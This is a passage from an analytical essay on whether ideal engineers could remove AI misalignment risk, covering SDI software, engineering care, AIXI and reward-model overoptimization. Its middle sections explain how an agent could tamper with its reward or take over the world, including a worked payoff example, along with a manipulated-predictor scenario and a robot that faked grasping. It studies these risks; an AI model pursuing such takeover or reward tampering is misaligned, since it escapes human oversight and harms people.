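The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, reported in December 1985. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) agrees with Parnas that software faces fairly inflexible limits of complexity and reliability, and that nobody can test a whole missile defence "short of a war". But it concludes that developers could produce suitable software within several years if they changed the architecture. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and left the software to integrate them afterwards. The panel preferred loosely coordinated groups of weapons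 that could act largely on their own. By its estimate, tight coordination improved performance by only about 20% in certain cases, and it caused many of the difficulties with reliability and testing.

If the parts of a defence were only loosely coordinated, engineers could use tests of the parts to infer how the whole would perform. The panel compares this with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody can test all at once either. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can apply that success rate to the whole force, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. Suppose a defence has three layers and each independently stops 80% of the warheads that reach it. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the warheads get through. But if one unforeseen type of decoy fools all three layers, the multiplication no longer applies, and an enemy would look for such a decoy. The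 panel's other reason for trusting the American missiles is that the weapons are diverse.

Parnas and the panel were therefore partly assessing different systems for different purposes. Parnas took literally Reagan's aim of making missiles obsolete, and eight nuclear explosions would be too many for that. The panel had in mind a defence good enough that no Soviet planner could be sure an attack would succeed. For that purpose, letting 8 in 1,000 through would be excellent. A change of architecture counts as better engineering if the class is "missile defences", but as a different product if the class is "tightly coordinated missile defences".

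The argument continued for years. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that software problems would cause a catastrophic failure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* reports this finding and disputes it. The full system was never built, so the question was never settled.

### How much the engineers know

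Parnas based his test on the skill of one of the best living engineers, himself. He wrote that he understood software engineering as well as anyone he knew. This is the weakest reading of "unlimited skill". A stronger reading could give the engineers all the knowledge that anyone could ever discover, and an even stronger one could give them a working solution.

The result of the test in Gillen and Barnett's case depends on whether the engineers have present or discoverable knowledge. Gillen and Barnett argue that AI capable of large-scale original science, such as curing cancer, must pursue outcomes flexibly, because nobody can tell it in advance how to overcome obstacles that nobody has met. Developers train AI by rewarding its behaviour, but many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. The system will therefore probably end up with a goal that its developers did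 not intend, and it will be hard to supervise. They say that this makes safety unlikely with current methods, though not impossible. If they are right, the best living engineers using today's methods would leave a large remainder, while engineers who knew everything discoverable might leave little or none.

The most generous assumption is that the engineers have what Yudkowsky calls a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He thinks people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to a change in the activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each artificial neuron in a neural network responds to its input. For decades, most networks used an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, and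 each sigmoid multiplies it by at most a quarter, so the sigmoids alone reduce the signal to less than a millionth of its original strength after ten layers. Its later replacement, ReLU, is max(x, 0), which passes the signal on undiminished whenever the input is positive. Earlier engineers could easily have written that formula, but they didn't know to use it.

The comparison makes it plausible that the best living engineers are missing something simple, but it does not show that alignment has a simple solution. Yudkowsky assumes success by describing the textbook's ideas as ones that work. This doesn't weaken his own argument, which is about what people lack today, but the same assumption would make the idealized-engineering test circular. It would be safer to grant the engineers a library of everything that anyone could discover, which might include a proof that no method works. The textbook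 also implicitly allows retries, since its writers presumably learned what works by trying things that did not.

### Three grades of care

Developers take reasonable care when they do what a sensible and competent developer would do, a standard that courts apply in their own ways. They follow best practice when they do what the most careful organisations do. Their execution is faultless when nobody makes a mistake.

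More care prevents slips, but it does not give engineers knowledge they lack. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky credits NASA with years of serious planning, testing and simulation for Mars Observer, which is about the best that engineers do in practice. If nobody suspected that vapour would collect in the feed lines, faultless execution of the same plan would have produced the same explosion. Viking 1's engineers, by contrast, presumably knew that an update should not overwrite the antenna software, so faultless execution would have saved the lander.

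The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl shows how the level of care assumed can change how a design is judged. According to a commenter in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, at least two people had described in classified reports how this type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities thought a technical fix was too expensive for such a risk, so the manuals instead prohibited operators from letting the reactor approach those conditions. But the control system did not display the figure operators needed to obey this rule, and a computer in a separate building had to calculate it.

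With reasonable care, operators would usually have obeyed the manual, but some risk of an explosion would have remained. With best practice, the authorities would have paid for the fix. With faultless execution, operators would never have broken the rule, so even the unmodified reactor would pass the test. A tester who assumes faultless execution can therefore approve a design that no real staff could run safely.

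If operators follow a vital rule correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one lapse in a thousand occasions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Oblinger argues in *Not If But When* that lapses will occur however carefully people arrange their safeguards for superintelligence, and that a valid method has to tolerate some of them. Assuming faultless execution is still useful for finding out whether any risk would remain, but best practice is a better assumption for estimating what an actual company could achieve.

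### Tasks that may have no end

Some people doubt that any amount of time would be enough. In *alignment is infinite* (2025), Kaarel Hänni separates a "big" alignment problem from several small ones. The big problem is to make things go well while humanity, or whatever follows it, keeps getting better at thinking forever. Hänni compares this problem to mathematics, which nobody will finish, and thinks the idea of a textbook that solves it is confused.

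The reasoning is that people can rarely understand a new way of thinking before it exists. Someone in 1900 could hardly have foreseen that the internet would need managing, let alone worked out how to manage it. People could not have prepared for language before they had any. Mathematicians used the axiomatic method for two thousand years before Kurt Gödel and others discovered some of the most important facts about it. If each gain in intelligence brings new ways of thinking, no protocol written beforehand can deal with them all. Hänni considers the objection that one finite method might meet every new challenge, and answers that such a method would itself have to keep developing.

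Hänni calls two of the small problems "quite solvable". One is to create something smarter than present-day humanity that is fine to create. Humanity next year will qualify, because it will have learned a little more. The other is to end the current period of danger from AI, which people could do by understanding the danger and banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Hänni thinks some text could probably specify a mind somewhat smarter than us that would spend a century destroying any AGI and then destroy itself. Hänni also guesses that a readable textbook teaching people to build such a guardian is "probably possible". Building a guardian that stayed ahead of humanity indefinitely would be "minimally incredibly difficult", and the guardian would have to continue the alignment work itself.

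The length of the period therefore matters a great deal. Hänni's argument leaves room for a finite solution if a system of limited ability runs for a century, but it implies that even unlimited preparation before launch is not enough for a system that improves forever. An endless task can still go well, as when doctors keep a particular disease under control for as long as they keep working, even though they will never finish medicine. Someone persuaded by Hänni should therefore grant the imagined engineers unlimited time after launch as well as before it, and then ask whether they could keep up with the system.

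Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who explains and extends Landry's arguments, think that they could not. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which summarises the theory, states that nobody can build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life, even in principle. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines that can maintain and reproduce all their own parts no longer depend on people.
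2. The parts vary, and they affect their surroundings in ways that nobody planned. Parts whose effects help them to last and multiply become more common, as in biological evolution.
3. Some of these effects make the environment better for machines and worse for people. Manufacturing chips, for instance, takes extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
4. The machines' built-in controls cannot detect and correct all of these effects.
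5. Over a long enough period, the Earth therefore becomes uninhabitable for people, whatever goals the machines started with.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts this with the more familiar worry about instrumental convergence, the tendency of AIs with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate steps. In Landry and Ellen's argument, selection produces the harm without any machine having to plan it. The risk would therefore remain even if alignment were solved in the limited sense that the first machines reliably pursued what people want. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, calls long-term alignment imposed from outside "strictly impossible".

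A critic in the discussion of Ellen's *The Control Problem* offered several counterexamples. Machines could leave Earth for the rest of the solar system. A more intelligent species can also restrain itself, as Hindus in India have done by not eating cows for many generations, though they could use the meat. Finally, engineers might give AI superhuman robustness, so that failures would be unlikely even over geological timescales. Ellen answered that a population of machines does not decide as a group, so some would stay on Earth even if others left. Ellen also argued that comparisons with human society leave out essential parts of the argument.

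The fourth step, that correction must eventually lose to selection, needs the most support. Engineers are very good at preventing some kinds of change. Suppose a machine stores an instruction in five copies, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption between checks, and follows the majority. The instruction is lost only if at least three copies are corrupted between the same two checks, which has a probability of about one in a hundred million, and more copies would lower it further. However, this protects only what somebody thought to write down, and Ellen is mainly concerned with physical side effects that no control system recognises as errors. A complete reply would need to show that machines can recognise those too. Pointing to a pressure in one direction is not enough to prove impossibility, which would require showing that machines cannot recognise these effects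 at any level of skill.

The critic concluded that the case shows at best "practical unsolvability", not logical impossibility. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. The idealized-engineering test falls between the two, because it counts a risk as inherent if ideal engineers could not remove it, even if the risk is not logically necessary. The length of time considered again makes a large difference. A constant 1% chance of disaster per decade leaves less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand years. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total risk stays below 2% forever. Landry and Ellen's conclusion requires that no engineering could make the risk fall fast enough, but the argument from selection does not establish how fast it could fall.

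### What waiting costs

Unlike the imagined engineers, real engineers face consequences when they wait. If an AI could find a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, spending ten more years on its safety would mean a million more deaths. The delay might well be justified, but somebody would have to decide whether to accept it.

Competitors also keep working during a delay. In 2022 Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. He thought that if all the powerful developers held back together, this would only postpone the deadline unless computer hardware and software stopped improving everywhere. Gillen and Barnett also worry that a less competent and less careful developer could accidentally release a misaligned AI.

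An invented example shows how much this can matter. A careful company's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company releases it today, and each further year of work halves that chance. Every year there is also a 5% chance that a careless rival releases a system certain to cause a catastrophe. If the company releases its AI safely, the danger from rivals ends.

| Years of waiting | Risk from the company's AI at release | Chance that a rival has caused a catastrophe first | Total risk |
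|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 9.8% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 14.3% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 40.1% | 40.1% |

With unlimited time and no rivals, the risk from the company's AI falls towards zero, so the test classes all of it as operational. In the example, though, the company's best option is to wait two years, which still leaves a 14% chance of catastrophe. It could do better only if its rivals waited too, an assumption implicit in "unlimited time".

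## Specifying unlimited compute

Computing power, or compute, needs separate treatment for two reasons. First, mathematicians have defined exactly what one kind of agent with unlimited compute would do, but nobody has a similar definition of unlimited care. Second, more compute can raise the risk, as Bengio and colleagues expect it to with agents, so a tester can't assume that it only helps.

### Diamond on a Jupiter-sized computer

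Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in 2015 that it chose research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. One way to simplify a problem is to remove all limits on compute, which is called unbounded analysis. Soares imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and for the sake of argument nobody minds what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. Soares thought nobody knew how to program it.

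He divides the program's work into three steps:

1. Model the world, using data from the machine's sensors.
2. Predict what would happen under each possible plan.
3. Rank the predicted outcomes and carry out a plan that leads to a good one.

Brute force helps with the first two. The machine can try every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the world, discard those that contradict its sensor data, and give more weight to the shorter ones. But each surviving hypothesis is code that predicts sensor readings, and no part of it is labelled "carbon atom", so the machine can't look inside and count diamonds. Any labels would also have to stay correct when the machine's theory of physics changes. It may start with atoms, move on to protons and electrons, and later discover quantum mechanics, but it has to keep making the same material throughout.

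The problem is much easier if the machine receives a score. Soares imagines a box that displays a picture with questions about it and marks the answers. The machine doesn't need to understand the box, because it can give the answers that its hypotheses predict will score well. He adds that the box must be indestructible. Otherwise the highest-scoring plan is very likely to break the box open and make it output full marks forever.

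So in 2015 people knew how to brute-force any task that came with a score nobody could tamper with. Making diamond doesn't come with such a score. A supervisor could press a button whenever the machine did something useful, but the machine could tamper with the button.

### Chess

Soares defends unbounded analysis with the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. He was right, as there was a man inside. But Poe also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step a calculating machine takes follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess necessarily follows from any other.

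In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfect chess. It would list every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ended, then work backwards from the wins, losses and draws, assuming that both players always choose their best move. The search is finite because the rules eventually end every game, but Shannon estimated that there were about 10^120 lines, far more than any computer could examine. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched a tiny fraction of them and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

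Soares concludes that anyone who couldn't write the program for a Jupiter-sized computer is probably missing concepts that a practical program would also need. Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, and a faster calculating machine would not have helped him. Kasparov's defeat came 47 years after Shannon's paper, so knowing a solution in principle is also little help in predicting when a practical one will arrive.

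The comparison with chess, though, makes the diamond problem look slightly easier than it is. Shannon never had to work out what winning meant, because the rules of chess define checkmate, whereas the diamond problem comes with no such definition of success.

### AIXI, an agent with unlimited compute

Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known mathematical ideal of an agent, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. It knows nothing about its world beforehand except that some computer program could generate it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes the main idea as taking the standard equations for planning in a known world and replacing the known world with a weighted mixture of all computable ones. At step k of a life that lasts m steps, AIXI chooses

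aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × w

where w is the sum of 2^(−length of q) over every program q that would turn the actions a₁…aₘ into the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The square brackets hold the total reward still to come. The weight w measures how plausible a whole history is. A program contributes to w only if it reproduces everything AIXI has seen so far, and each extra bit of length halves its contribution. The alternating max and Σ resemble Shannon's search. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI takes the best action on its own turn and then averages over the world's possible responses, whereas a chess program would assume the worst one.

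Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers once, and only two programs still fit its experience. One is 10 bits long and predicts that lever A gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives nothing. The other is 12 bits long and predicts that A gives nothing and B gives a reward of 10. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Lever A has an expected reward of 0.8 and lever B of 2, so AIXI pulls B, although it will probably get nothing.

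This also shows how AIXI is optimal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains that no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. Another agent may do better in a particular world.

No computer, even one the size of Jupiter, can work out AIXI's choices exactly in a finite time. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. A tester should therefore specify whether "unlimited compute" means any finite amount, which is enough for perfect chess, or an infinite amount, which AIXI requires.

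AIXI also has advantages that have nothing to do with compute. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI treats itself as acting on the world from outside, so nothing in the world can overwrite how it chooses. A real computer is part of the world, and someone can unplug it. Using AIXI as the ideal case therefore assumes that the agent is indestructible as well as infinitely fast. AIXI also can't represent a world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable worlds and AIXI isn't computable (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025).

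### Why AIXI would take over its own reward

Suppose that people reward AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key is pressed. This is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) concludes that if a course of action would let AIXI take over the world and give itself the maximum reward from then on, AIXI would find it and carry it out. A weak agent with the same goal just does its job, because it can't find a better way to get reward.

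In a made-up example, honest work earns an agent 8 points a step. A takeover earns nothing for the first 1,000 steps, then has a 90% chance of earning 10 points a step and a 10% chance of earning nothing. Over a million steps, honest work earns 8 million points and the takeover an expected 8.99 million. Over 2,000 steps, honest work earns 16,000 and the takeover an expected 9,000. An agent that plans far ahead therefore has a reason to take over that a short-sighted one lacks.

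In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) extend the argument to other agents that learn their goals from what they observe. For example, a gardening robot whose owner types in a score each evening could conclude that the score depends on the garden, or that it depends on what someone types. Both hypotheses fit all the evidence until someone types a score that doesn't reflect the garden, which the robot can do itself by typing a 10. If it then receives a 10, that refutes the first hypothesis, but no observation could ever refute the second, because the robot learns about its goal only through the score.

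Their argument rests on six assumptions, which run roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts accordingly.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs it little.
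5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough options.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

More compute makes it easier to believe that an agent will think of the hypotheses, investigate them sensibly and outwit people. It does much less to support the other three assumptions, which depend on how the imagined engineers design the agent and what they let it do.

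The 2021 paper uses that leeway to propose a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and aims only at the reward for the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent has already received all its rewards for that episode, so affecting the outside world would gain it nothing. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor and, under a further assumption, that it eventually learns that the outside world has no bearing on its reward. Their work therefore supports calling the risk inherent to agents that maximize long-term reward in the open world, but it also shows that an agent can learn from reward and avoid the risk, at least for users who need only an adviser in a sealed room.

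In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a different change, in which the agent judges its plans by its current reward function. The agent then has no reason to rewrite the function so that everything earns maximum reward, because the current function gives no credit for doing so. But the agent might still give the function misleading input by covering a camera, so this removes only part of the problem.

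It is disputed whether any of this describes trained systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a disagreement between two pseudonymous writers, TurnTrout and gwern. TurnTrout argues that agents aim at reward only under conditions too narrow to matter for future AI, while gwern argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods produce agents that do. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, so a system trained this way might end up wanting something else, much as a monk can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. But an agent that has to do well at games it has never seen must find out what earns points and then do it, which amounts to pursuing reward whatever it "really" wants. AIXI's equation maximizes reward by definition, so a tester who reasons from AIXI to trained systems implicitly assumes that gwern is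 right.

One possible way to make the agent safer is to change what it wants. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI to agents whose goals are not an external reward. That removes the button, but someone still has to write down the goal, which was the original difficulty in the diamond problem. Changing the goal also might not remove the drive for power. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that AIXI-like agents acquire power even when it brings them no immediate advantage in reward.

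### Hypotheses that manipulate the predictor

Perhaps engineers could avoid these problems by keeping only AIXI's method of prediction and leaving out the actions and rewards. Paul Christiano has argued that even this ideal predictor could be dangerous, because some of its simplest hypotheses might contain minds with aims of their own. The argument goes like this:

1. The predictor gives short programs the most weight, and some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws.
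2. Intelligent life could evolve in some of those universes.
3. Its members might work out that beings elsewhere make important decisions with a predictor of this kind.
4. They could arrange for some part of their universe to reproduce the data that such a predictor sees, so that the program simulating them gains weight.
5. At a moment that matters, they could output a false prediction that leads the predictor's users to do what they want.

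The predictor penalizes hypotheses only for their length, however absurd they sound. The honest hypothesis has to specify our laws of physics and pick out one camera's data from everything in our universe. The manipulators' program can leave some of that to its inhabitants, who look for data streams worth influencing. If the honest hypothesis takes 600 bits and the manipulators' program takes 580, the manipulators' program gets 2^20, or about a million, times the weight. If the manipulators' program takes 620 bits instead, it gets only about a millionth of the honest hypothesis's weight.

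The simplest reply is that nobody knows these lengths. Another is that a program that makes a confident false prediction loses nearly all its weight at once. This is a good defence of the predictor's long-run accuracy, but one false prediction may be enough to make a critical attempt fail if people rely on it.

The most practical reply to Christiano's argument is that no real predictor would have enough compute to simulate universes, and designers can also penalize slow programs directly. This seems right, and it means that compute is not purely a benefit, since the danger in the argument exists because the predictor has enough compute to run the manipulators.

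### When more search lowers the true score

A much simpler experiment shows the same tendency in real systems. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then use its scores to improve another model. The reward model is only a proxy for people's judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when the search for high proxy scores goes too far.

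Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), as correct. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues then checked how the large model scored that answer.

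They describe the amount of selection by d, the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. This measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the model would normally write. The true score, counted from the average answer, follows

true score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Here is the result if α is 1 and β is 0.1, values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

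| d | Answers to choose from (n) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 7 | 5 × 10^21 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 7 × 10^43 | 0 |
| 12 | 9 × 10^62 | −2.4 |

The true score peaks at 2.5. By d = 10 the search result is no better than the first answer, and beyond that it is worse. Gao and colleagues tested the formula only up to n = 60,000, or a d of about 3.2, so the lower rows are extrapolation. They did see true scores rise and then fall in their experiments.

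Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, d(α − β log d), which declines more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Engineers with unlimited compute could stop at the peak, but the proxy's score doesn't show them where it is. To find it, they would have to check some answers against the true judge, and if they could do that without limit, they wouldn't need the proxy.

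Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, held up better under selection. Ideal engineers would therefore spend compute on the proxy as well as on the search. But a proxy that matched the judge perfectly would also reproduce the judge's mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball instead of actually grasping it. Their own experiment could not show such errors because it treated the large model's judgments as correct by definition.

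Going back to the judge helps more. If developers split the training into k rounds and retrain the proxy on fresh judgements each time, the reinforcement learning formula gains a term, βd log k, which is 2.3βd for ten rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. If it holds, the tester has to specify the amount of fresh judgement separately from compute.

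### Larger models and longer reasoning

Research on more recent models is mixed on whether extra compute makes misalignment better or worse. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is the part that repeats whenever the model tries the same task, as it would if the model consistently pursued the wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper defines incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

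Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially more incoherent. However, giving the models a larger reasoning budget made most of them slightly less incoherent.

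Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were if anything less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That may be a fair forecast for AI with limited compute, but it doesn't carry over to the ideal case. In one experiment, averaging several answers to each question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Suppose a model's error is 100, with 20 from bias and 80 from variance. Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 5 and the total to 25, and as the number of answers grows without limit, the total approaches 20. Unlimited compute would thus remove the accidents but not the errors the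 model makes every time. Averaging is impractical for many real-world actions because they can't be undone and tried again.

Hägele and colleagues worry about the kind of bias that arises when developers train a system towards the wrong objective. They think it could dominate as more capable models become better at everything else. It hardly came up in their own work because their tasks had well-defined right answers.

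### Is vast compute the wrong thing to assume?

In the replies to MIRI's post, Jacob Cannell objected that assuming vast compute might make the problem harder than the real one. He argued that a machine with a Jupiter-sized computer would try to predict the far future in great detail, and someone would then have to specify what counts as good across that entire future. Cannell would start with a small model of the world and let the model and the values grow together, as they do in children. Soares answered that anyone with too much computing power doesn't have to use it.

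This is correct about machines, but another commenter explained that assuming unlimited compute can lead researchers to the wrong questions. AIXI can treat one detailed model as the true one, so it seems mysterious how "diamond" could survive the discovery that atoms have parts. A system with limited compute never has a single true model and switches between rough and detailed ones as needed. The practical task is to keep "carbon" in one model matched to the right pattern in the other.

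The replies also contain a good test of the 2015 method. Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm, but he also described another possible answer, that it's "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

The second answer has proved much closer to the truth. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI's theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Language models can discuss diamond in terms of gemstones, carbon atoms or quantum mechanics, though nobody first worked out how to build one by brute force. Soares's rule that an in-principle solution should come first has failed as a guide to when people would be ready to build capable AI.

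The test has done better as a guide to reliability, which was Soares's main concern. In 2015 he conceded that trial and error had produced many useful applications, but said it would not be enough for superintelligence. Today a programmer might approach the diamond problem by using one neural network to predict the results of each plan and another to estimate how much diamond they contain. Soares had no such program. But the second network's estimate is only a proxy, and a search run on a Jupiter-sized computer would favor the plans whose diamond content it most overestimates.

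### Exhaustive tests and the missing judge

AI has advanced particularly far in areas where its work can be checked reliably. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean is about as close as anyone has come to Soares's indestructible box. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

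Most questions about safety have no such checker. Unlimited compute would still remove one part of Parnas's objection to the missile shield, that a large program has too many states for anyone to test. A program with 300 on-off settings has about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an unlimited computer could try them all. But it would try them in a simulation, and somebody has to decide what the simulation includes.

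Soares describes a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell that shows how this can go wrong. They used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design worked as a radio receiver, picking up a signal from a nearby computer and amplifying it. If they had tested it exhaustively on a virtual circuit board that left out radio waves, they would never have found out that it depended on the other computer.

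Even if the simulation is perfect, someone has to judge which simulated futures are acceptable. At one a minute, without breaks, a person would need about 1,900 years to judge a billion of them. The engineers could use an AI judge instead, but they would need a reason to trust it, and running it faster wouldn't give them one. With unlimited compute, they can run every test they can describe, but they still have to decide what counts as a pass. Anyone applying the idealized-engineering test who also grants the engineers a perfect judge is idealizing something other than compute, and may well be assuming away the hard part of the problem.

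## How solved alignment gets assumed, and how to detect it

Someone who believes that misalignment is only an engineering problem might argue as follows, counting a system as misaligned if it does something its developers did not intend:

1. Ideal engineering makes systems do what their developers intend.
2. A misaligned system does something its developers did not intend.
3. Under ideal engineering, the probability of misalignment is therefore zero.
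4. A risk that vanishes under ideal engineering is operational.
5. Every misalignment risk is therefore operational.

The argument is valid, but it uses no facts about AI, so it reaches the same conclusion whether a system's goals are easy to set or impossible to control. The same reasoning falsely implies that perpetual-motion machines stop only because of poor workmanship, since their builders intend them to run forever and ideal engineering would make them do so.

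A tester should first choose the ideal conditions E* and then work out R(S, E*), the risk that remains under them. In the circular argument, E* is instead whatever conditions make R(S, E*) zero, so the operational part, R(S, E now) − R(S, E*), is the whole of the present risk. But such conditions may not exist. No conditions would make a perpetual motion machine work, so "ideal engineers" who could build one are impossible, and a claim about what they would achieve tells us nothing about real machines. The same may be true for some kinds of AI.

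Few people would accept these five steps if someone wrote them out, but a vague description of the engineers' resources can have the same effect.

### Skill, care and results

"Unlimited skill at building AI" is ambiguous. If it means fast and accurate programming, statistics and chip design, its effect on misalignment is an open question. If it includes skill at giving an AI the intended goals, then assuming an unlimited amount of it assumes that alignment is solved. Similarly, a surgeon who can make any cut perfectly may or may not be able to save a patient whose cancer has spread, but one with unlimited skill at curing patients can do so by definition. Yudkowsky also assumes solved alignment, in the form of knowledge rather than skill, when he imagines a textbook from the future containing ideas that already work.

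After an accident, people often reason that somebody must have been careless, or it would not have happened. If that were always right, unlimited care would prevent every accident, including those nobody could have foreseen, and NASA would count as careless with Mars Observer simply because it lost the probe. A tester can avoid this mistake by describing care as a procedure that engineers could follow perfectly and still fail, such as having two people review every change and investigating each anomaly before continuing.

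Solved alignment can also enter through the definition of alignment. Yudkowsky writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". This deliberately low standard suits his purpose, and he accepts any method that gives good reason beforehand to expect survivors. But if a tester grants the engineers solved alignment in this sense and then asks whether AI would kill everyone, the definition makes the answer no. It even rules out extinction in a war between obedient AIs, which better control over each AI's goals might do nothing to prevent.

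### Alignment by motive or by result

Paul Christiano defines alignment by motive instead. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later named this intent alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave the stereotypical example of a misaligned AI, which wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

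Christiano counts an AI as aligned even if it buys its operator apples because it wrongly believes the operator wants them. Knowing more about the operator would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. An AI that wants to harm its operator is misaligned even if a secure box makes it harmless.

Definitions also differ over whether an aligned AI follows the operator's wishes or the operator's real interests. Combining the two choices gives four definitions, which disagree about simple cases:

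| An AI is aligned if it … | Buys apples, wrongly thinking the operator wants them | Knowingly buys harmful cigarettes because the operator wants them | Buys the right fruit, but only to avoid punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| tries to do what the operator wants (intent alignment) | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| does what the operator wants | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| tries to serve the operator's interests | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
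| serves the operator's interests | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned |

A tester who assumes the engineers have an AI that always does what the operator wants has already ruled out the risk that it buys the wrong fruit by mistake. Assuming only intent alignment, meaning that the AI tries to do what the operator wants, leaves that risk open, along with some much larger ones. An AI that sincerely tries to help might corrupt what people want by giving them persuasive but mistaken moral arguments, or pleasures they can't resist. It might also faithfully serve an operator who wants too much power.

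In the discussion of Christiano's post, a commenter considers hypothetical figures in which intent alignment cuts a risk from 10% to 3%. If the harm is any catastrophe from AI, assuming intent alignment leaves a 3% risk, which is a real result. But the same assumption leaves zero risk by definition if the harm is an AI trying to do something its operators don't want. An idealization is therefore circular only for a particular harm, and a tester can safely assume intent alignment when studying wars between obedient AIs.

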